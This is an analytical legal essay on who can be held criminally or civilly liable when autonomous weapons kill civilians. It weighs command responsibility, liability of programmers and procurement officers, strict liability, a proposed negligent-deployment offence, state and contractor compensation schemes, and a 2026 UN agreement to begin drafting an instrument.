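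But Saxon's alternative also needs definitions, because somebody has to decide which choices involve complex values and how many seconds a person needs to make them. A pause also doesn't guarantee that anyone will think. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people in Gaza as targets and left the approval to human analysts. According to reports cited in the paper, analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male. The system allowed human judgment, but superiors who demanded more targets faster left little time for it. That is a failure of command as much as of design, and a prosecutor could use it against those superiors.

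Anna-Katharina Ferl, who reviewed Saxon's *Fighting Machines* for *Ethics and International Affairs* in 2022, praises the breadth of its legal analysis but finds its central argument about dignity less persuasive. Saxon asks readers to choose between saving lives in the short term and preserving soldiers' moral agency in the long term. Ferl thinks this is a false choice, because an operator who blindly follows biased data injures both the victim's dignity and the operator's own. She also doubts that soldiers show the moral judgment Saxon credits them with. She points out that he quotes a reflective Vietnam veteran but does not account for the soldiers who committed atrocities in the same war. Finally, she regards design as only one political response to these weapons and thinks another, international regulation, may be more urgent.

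The point about soldiers is the most relevant to command responsibility, which exists because subordinates commit crimes. Co-active design would make it easier to identify and convict a tactical commander who attacks a market, and then to ask what the general did about it, but it would not stop a commander who wants to attack. Saxon admits that even these benefits shrink as the weapons get faster.

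### When no subordinate has committed a crime

Saxon's account of superiors does not cover a drone attack on civilians when no human subordinate is guilty. Suppose an operator launches the drone carefully and sees only blurred vehicles. A general with a sharper picture recognises families and could press the override, but does nothing. Command responsibility does not apply, because the operator has committed no crime for the general to prevent or punish. The prosecutor would have to charge the general directly with committing the crime by culpable omission. That charge would also fail if the general did not know about the families. As *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) explains, accidents that nobody intended or knew about fall outside the definitions of war crimes.

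Some lawyers would solve this by treating the machine as the subordinate, as Buchan and Tsagourias proposed in 2020 for autonomous cyber weapons. They argue that a commander can give such a weapon orders, monitor it, correct it and withdraw it, much as with a soldier. Whether this amounts to effective control depends on how predictable the weapon is and whether the commander can intervene. They accept that command responsibility cannot arise if the weapon pursues a goal of its own outside the framework of command.

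Scharf and Bazzy extend command responsibility to what they call "digital subordinates". A commander traditionally has to train subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For an AI system, training would mean designing and testing it to respect the laws of war, and stepping in would mean monitoring it and overriding it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system, since software cannot be blamed. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders. The "should have known" standard appeals to prosecutors because it would make negligent supervision of a machine criminal. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability and believe judges could make the change without a new treaty.

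Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, had already argued against this kind of solution because control over a tool differs in kind from control over people. Commanders replace and withdraw every sort of weapon, but nobody calls a missile a subordinate. The signs of effective control that the ICC listed in Bemba's 2016 trial judgment include powers to promote and discipline, which make sense only for human beings. A superior must also be able to punish offenders or refer them to the authorities. Nobody can do either to a drone, and reprogramming it is a repair rather than a punishment.

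Spadaro's other main objection is that a subordinate must have committed a full crime, including its mental element, and a machine has no intent. According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the physical act is enough, because a superior can be guilty even when a human subordinate has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the necessary intent. In a 2023 lecture at the University of Oxford, she suggested that dangerous animals might be a closer comparison. When the law holds owners responsible for such animals, it applies a form of strict liability, not command responsibility.

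Scharf and Bazzy's proposal answers the objection about punishment by disciplining humans instead of machines. But they agree that AI has no intent, so it remains unclear whose crime the general should have prevented. Their main example, Lavender, does not really need the new concept. It recommended targets and people approved them, so it was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, and a court could examine the guilt of those human subordinates. According to the press reports they cite, Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong about up to one in ten. If analysts knew this and approved names almost automatically, a prosecutor could try to prove recklessness where the law allows it, and then pursue their superiors in the ordinary way.

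The concept of "digital subordinates" would matter most when the drone fires by itself and every human subordinate has acted properly. Spadaro warns that it would then make anyone supposedly in control of the weapon criminally liable as a superior for negligence. Gerald Mako's Lieber Institute post, *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), has the same difficulty. It states that command responsibility "fails when applied to AWS", but later recommends it as a key mechanism against commanders who should have known of serious defects. That recommendation works only if a human subordinate is guilty or the law changes. Spadaro has the better reading of current law, and a judge who accepted "digital subordinates" would be making new law while trying a defendant under it.

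Spadaro still thinks the superior's duties are useful. The superior should make sure that operators understand how the weapon works, how it may malfunction and how to deactivate it, and should limit where and when they use it. No one may be criminally responsible for the first malfunction that kills civilians, but it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. The superior may then have to withdraw the weapon from use until engineers have corrected the fault. If an operator uses it again with the state of mind that the crime requires, the superior who allowed this can be guilty too.

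At the ICC, however, that condition is hard to meet. Spadaro notes that the court's appeal judges interpret the default rule on intent as requiring virtual certainty about future events. After one malfunction, the operator may know only that another is possible. The general's negligence would then be easy to prove, but the operator would have committed no crime for which the general could be held responsible.

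## Developers, procurement officers and harm for which nobody is guilty

If an autonomous drone kills civilians although its operator and commanders acted properly, a prosecutor can still consider whether the people who built or bought it are responsible. By Saxon's account, a 2014 conference paper by the American law professor Geoffrey Corn proposes making the officer in charge of procuring the weapon, the "Compliance Commander", criminally responsible for its "misconduct" whenever no soldier or field commander is at fault. Corn wants testing standards high enough to ensure the weapon works consistently in its foreseen uses. The officer who approves it vouches that it has met those standards and takes responsibility for later failures.

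Corn's rule is attractive because the officer who approved a weapon can always be identified. But even a very good weapon is almost certain to make an unlawful attack if it is used often enough. If a thoroughly tested drone makes an unlawful attack on one mission in 10,000, and an army flies 50,000 missions with it, the army should expect about five such attacks, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Under Corn's rule, an officer who had done the job perfectly would almost certainly become a criminal because of missions flown years later by strangers. Few careful officers would sign, and those who had signed would have a reason to hide malfunctions.

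Saxon accepts only part of the proposal. He thinks criminal responsibility may be appropriate for a Compliance Commander who knowingly approves a flawed weapon, or recklessly approves one without first validating its capabilities, subsystems and failsafe mechanisms. He offers this as *lex ferenda*, the law as it ought to be, so a prosecutor could not simply rely on it today. He also thinks designers should be liable if they deliberately create a weapon that will not comply with international law.

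An officer would therefore be guilty under Saxon's rule for approving the drone after reading that it mistakes buses for troop carriers, or for approving it for use in cities knowing that nobody has tested it in one. An officer who orders every sensible test but misses a fault that none of them could reveal would be innocent under Saxon's rule and guilty only under Corn's.

Existing law might offer a basis for some of these prosecutions. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Gaeta, whom Marta Bo quotes in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, suggests that if this duty also binds the individuals who develop or acquire weapons, a serious breach could make them criminally responsible. However, Article 36 is addressed to states, and reading a personal crime into it would be a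 considerable step for a court.

### What a programmer could foresee

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the company in March 2019 but charged the safety driver the following year, after federal investigators found failings by both. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo (2024) gives this as an example of a tendency to blame the user of an autonomous system and overlook its makers. She asks when a programmer could be guilty of a war crime as a perpetrator rather than as someone else's accomplice. This matters in the hardest cases, where nobody else has committed a crime that the programmer could have assisted.

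The main obstacle is causation, since months or years may separate the programming from the deaths. Bo would attribute a harm to programmers if they could understand and foresee the risk, and if preventing it was among their "functional obligations" (roughly, part of their job).

In the convoy example, the programmer's responsibility would depend on why the drone mistook the families for soldiers. The programmer could be responsible if the recognition algorithm was badly designed, but would not be if an outside firm had wrongly labelled the training pictures and the programmer could not have known. If the enemy had fed the drone false data, a court would have to ask whether the programmer could have foreseen that kind of attack and protected the drone against it. Bo also points out that programmers may update the software or change the target settings shortly before or even during an operation.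 A programmer who does this may be able to foresee the danger of a particular attack, and is then in much the same position as an operator.

The prosecutor must also prove a guilty mind. Bo says that a programmer's negligence cannot amount to a war crime, and that lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness is enough at the ICC. If recklessness is not enough, programmers will escape conviction in most of the cases Bo expects, because hardly any of them intend to kill civilians.

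Bo's position exposes an inconsistency in the seventh chapter of Saxon's dissertation. Saxon would punish procurement officers for recklessness but mentions only deliberate wrongdoing by designers, even though they usually know more about a weapon's faults than the officer who buys it. He removes this difference in the next chapter, where he calls on states to criminalise the intentional or reckless design, manufacture, procurement and programming of autonomous weapons in violation of international law.

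Saxon also wants a separate crime of designing, making, buying or using a weapon that lacks a co-active design. This would be much easier to prove, because the prosecutor would not have to show that an engineer foresaw an attack on a convoy. Presumably it would be enough to show that the engineer knew what kind of weapon it was.

### The argument against strict liability

None of these rules covers an engineer or procurement officer who was honest and careful. A court could convict them only under strict liability. Saxon defines strict liability broadly, to cover any offence for which the accused's state of mind is irrelevant to at least one element of the prohibited act.

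Saxon starts from the premise that guilt is personal. In the 2006 Naletilić appeal, the ICTY's judges required that the "fundamental characteristics of a war crime be mirrored in the perpetrator's mind". They held that the prosecution had to prove that the accused was aware of the facts that made the war international. Saxon reads this as an implicit rejection of strict liability.

As Saxon acknowledges, the ICC's Elements of Crimes takes the opposite position on that point and does not require a perpetrator to be aware of the facts that made a conflict international or internal. The drafters therefore dropped the mental requirement for one element of a war crime. But that exception is a poor argument for another about the victims' status, because deliberately attacking civilians is a crime in both kinds of war, whereas the civilian status of the people in the convoy decides whether there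 was a crime at all.

Saxon's next premise is that lowering the standard endangers the presumption of innocence. But the presumption is a rule about proof. If a legislature made it a crime to approve a weapon that later kills civilians unlawfully, the prosecutor would still have to prove the approval and the unlawful deaths. Saxon therefore also needs the principle that legislators may not remove fault from the definition of a serious crime. The Naletilić judges seem to have assumed something like this principle when they tied the presumption to *mens rea*.

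Saxon's view of human dignity gives a principled reason not to punish a careful officer. He holds that part of a person's dignity lies in the ability to judge and restrain their own conduct, and such punishment ignores how the officer used that ability. He describes convicting innocent people as a gross violation of their dignity. He also expects strict liability to weaken the sense of personal accountability on which the laws of war depend. That seems plausible, since taking care would no longer protect anyone from prison.

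The victims also have dignity, and Saxon concedes that leaving their deaths unpunished is an affront to it. He gives the accused priority because they stand to lose their liberty, and cites the American judge John Marshall Harlan's view that convicting an innocent man is far worse than letting a guilty one go free. The argument is even stronger here than in an ordinary trial, because nobody is guilty and a conviction would give the families of the dead a substitute for a culprit. Saxon therefore calls a limited accountability gap "the price society pays to avoid a substantial 'dignity gap'".

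This is a convincing reason not to imprison blameless people. But it doesn't establish how many unpunished deaths a society should tolerate, and much of the argument depends on the word "limited".

### Unpunished deaths in ordinary war

Saxon's evidence that harm for which nobody is guilty can be tolerated comes from wars fought without autonomous weapons. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, a German officer in the international force in Afghanistan, ordered an airstrike in Kunduz province on fuel the Taliban had stolen. The strike allegedly killed more than a hundred civilians. German prosecutors dropped the case in April 2010 on the grounds that Klein had not known civilians were there.

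Nobody was convicted for the large-scale civilian harm at Kunduz, but prosecutors could at least investigate what a person believed about the people near the fuel. If a drone had found the fuel and attacked by itself, there might have been no such beliefs, and prosecutors would have had to investigate what people thought about the drone in general. Both cases could end without a conviction, even though prosecutors would have much less to examine in the drone case.

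Kevin Jon Heller made a more general comparison in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A reliable cruise missile will sometimes malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier may attack a vehicle sincerely believing it is an enemy tank. Criminal law treats both as accidents. According to Bo's reply, Heller thinks responsibility gaps caused by autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects them to be smaller because machines, in his view, will misidentify fewer targets.

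Heller asks the right question, but error rates alone are not enough to answer it, because the number of attacks also matters. If human crews hit the wrong people in 5% of their attacks and carry out 100, they make five mistakes. If autonomous drones do so in only 2% of attacks, but are so cheap and quick that the army carries out 1,000 with them, they make twenty. That is four times as many mistaken attacks, and it may also be harder to find anyone to prosecute for them.

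Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison properly. Reliable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and developers measure a machine's accuracy on sample data that may not resemble the next battlefield. It is also often artificial to count a mistake as either human or mechanical, because people choose and label the training data, and the resulting software then influences what other people decide to attack.

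Bo also objects that an existing gap in responsibility does not excuse a new one. She cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how several people can contribute to a strike that kills civilians while each of them feels blameless. For example, the analyst thinks the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the analyst's information was good. Bo suspects that armed forces often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system, and AI adds more people whom the others can blame.

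This weakens Heller's comparison more than Saxon's, because Heller uses the present level of unpunished harm as the benchmark, whereas Saxon needs only the principle that a fair legal system will leave some harm unpunished. But Bo's objection does affect Saxon's use of Kunduz. A decision not to prosecute one officer doesn't establish that nobody in the chain was careless, and a legislature could choose to punish carelessness, unlike bad luck.

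### An offence of negligent deployment

Igor Vuletić, a Croatian professor of criminal law, advocates a new crime called Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (2025). It would cover people and organisations responsible for designing, deploying or operating fully autonomous weapons, if their negligence causes unlawful harm or creates a substantial risk of it. Vuletić wants all states to harmonise their criminal laws and adopt this offence or a comparable one.

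The proposal avoids most of Saxon's objection to strict liability, because a negligent engineer has done something wrong by falling below the standard of a reasonable engineer. An engineer who met that standard would not be convicted, whatever harm the drone later caused.

Saxon writes that conduct must be intentional to be criminal. Taken literally, this would still count against an offence of negligent deployment, because it would rule out all crimes of negligence. Yet he reports without objection that the ICC can convict military commanders who negligently failed to learn of their subordinates' crimes. If negligence is enough to convict a general of a war crime, it is hard to see why it should not be enough to convict a weapons designer of a lesser offence. The name "negligent deployment" also helps, since it describes the wrong accurately without labelling a careless person a murderer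 of civilians.

There is also a practical case for punishing people who fail to find out what they should know. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that because modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive, users have more opportunities to remain ignorant of the risks to civilians, even after an earlier attack has killed some. An offence that required knowledge would let these users escape liability by remaining ignorant.

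Courts would find it hard to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A court trying a surgeon can ask other surgeons about established practice, but there may be little established practice for a new kind of weapon, and much of what exists is secret. Judges might then treat the deaths themselves as proof of carelessness, which would in effect reintroduce strict liability. Vuletić's proposed offence would be fairer if legislators first specified the tests and records they expected. Saxon's list of duties for states would help, because he wants the law to require designers, manufacturers and procurement officers to record their decisions about whether a weapon can comply with international law.

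Even a well-drafted offence does not cover every case. If the engineers tested the drone properly, the procurement officer checked their work and the operator behaved sensibly, nobody was negligent.

### Making states and manufacturers pay

Saxon turns from punishment to compensation and prevention when nobody is guilty of the harm. He finds no rules in the laws of war, human rights law or international criminal law that make companies responsible for harm caused by weapons they made. He therefore borrows three principles from environmental law, where governments and courts have long dealt with dangerous technologies and uncertain causes.

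The preventive principle obliges a state to take care before damage occurs, and to take more care when an activity is more dangerous. Saxon places new autonomous weapons in the most hazardous category. A state would have to review their legality, monitor how their component systems interact and check that people can work with them effectively in the field. He cites a 1996 settlement in which the United States agreed to pay Iran nearly $132 million, including compensation for an Iranian airliner that an American warship had shot down in 1988. Bad design helped to cause the deaths, because the ship's display did not show the crew whether the approaching aircraft was climbing or descending, and this contributed to their belief that it was a military plane.

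Under the precautionary principle, a state must not wait for scientific certainty before acting. Saxon's example is *Tatar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used sodium cyanide. Nobody had proved that the chemical caused the illness in question, but the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had a duty to assess and reduce the danger. Similarly, an army that could not explain why its drone attacked a bus would have to investigate and take precautions before it had a full explanation.

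The polluter pays principle makes whoever causes pollution bear its cost. Saxon adapts it into a rule that the "Major Contractor pays". He chooses the main contractor because an injured family could hardly discover which part had failed in a weapon like the F-35 fighter, which has 300,000 parts from more than 1,400 suppliers. Under Saxon's rule, the family would claim from Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main contractor, which could then sue the supplier it considered responsible.

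Saxon admits that this is close to the strict liability he rejects in criminal law. He thinks it acceptable because a company that pays damages does not go to prison and can pass the cost on to its customers. The distinction is sound, but passing on the cost weakens his claim that the rule would also make manufacturers more careful. If the defence ministry pays a higher price for the next drone, taxpayers bear the loss. Manufacturers then have a financial reason to be careful only if the ministry can buy from a safer competitor.

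Saxon's scheme may also leave some harms for which neither the state nor the manufacturer is responsible. Under his test, a state that did not intentionally break the law would be responsible only if its preventive and precautionary measures were inadequate. The manufacturer would be responsible if the weapon malfunctioned. But a drone may work exactly as designed and still attack a civilian convoy that looked like a military column to its sensors. If the state's measures were also adequate, the victims' families might get nothing from either.

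Rebecca Crootof's proposal in *War Torts* (2016) deals with this case more directly. She imagines autonomous weapons sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village or bringing down a passenger jet when nobody has acted intentionally or recklessly. She agrees with Saxon that nobody can be criminally liable in such cases, and adds that nobody should be. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. She proposes making states liable for "war torts", which are serious violations of the laws of war, whether or not any individual is guilty. The victims' families would not have to identify a faulty part or a careless official.

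Crootof's approach is better suited to compensating victims, because the state chose to use the weapon and can afford to pay. Saxon's contractor rule puts more pressure on the companies that could make the weapon safer, so the two approaches could be combined. Both would require governments to accept new obligations, since Saxon argues by analogy and no court has to apply a principle about pollution to a case about drones.

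### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments took a small step towards new obligations on 21 November 2026, at a Geneva conference on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The chair said the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*). Reuters reported that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, which weakened the agreement.

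An agreement to begin drafting creates no new crime and changes nobody's liability. Governments have not yet decided whether the eventual instrument will deal with individual guilt. They can build on the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a provisional draft by a group of government experts. It describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention, which is close to the definition Saxon uses.

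In September 2026 Human Rights Watch urged governments to preserve the experts' "measures to promote accountability", which could mean anything from internal inquiries to prosecutions. It also praised provisions that would make the weapons traceable and explainable. Such provisions would help a prosecutor find out what an engineer or commander knew, as Saxon's electronic records would, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the same state of mind.
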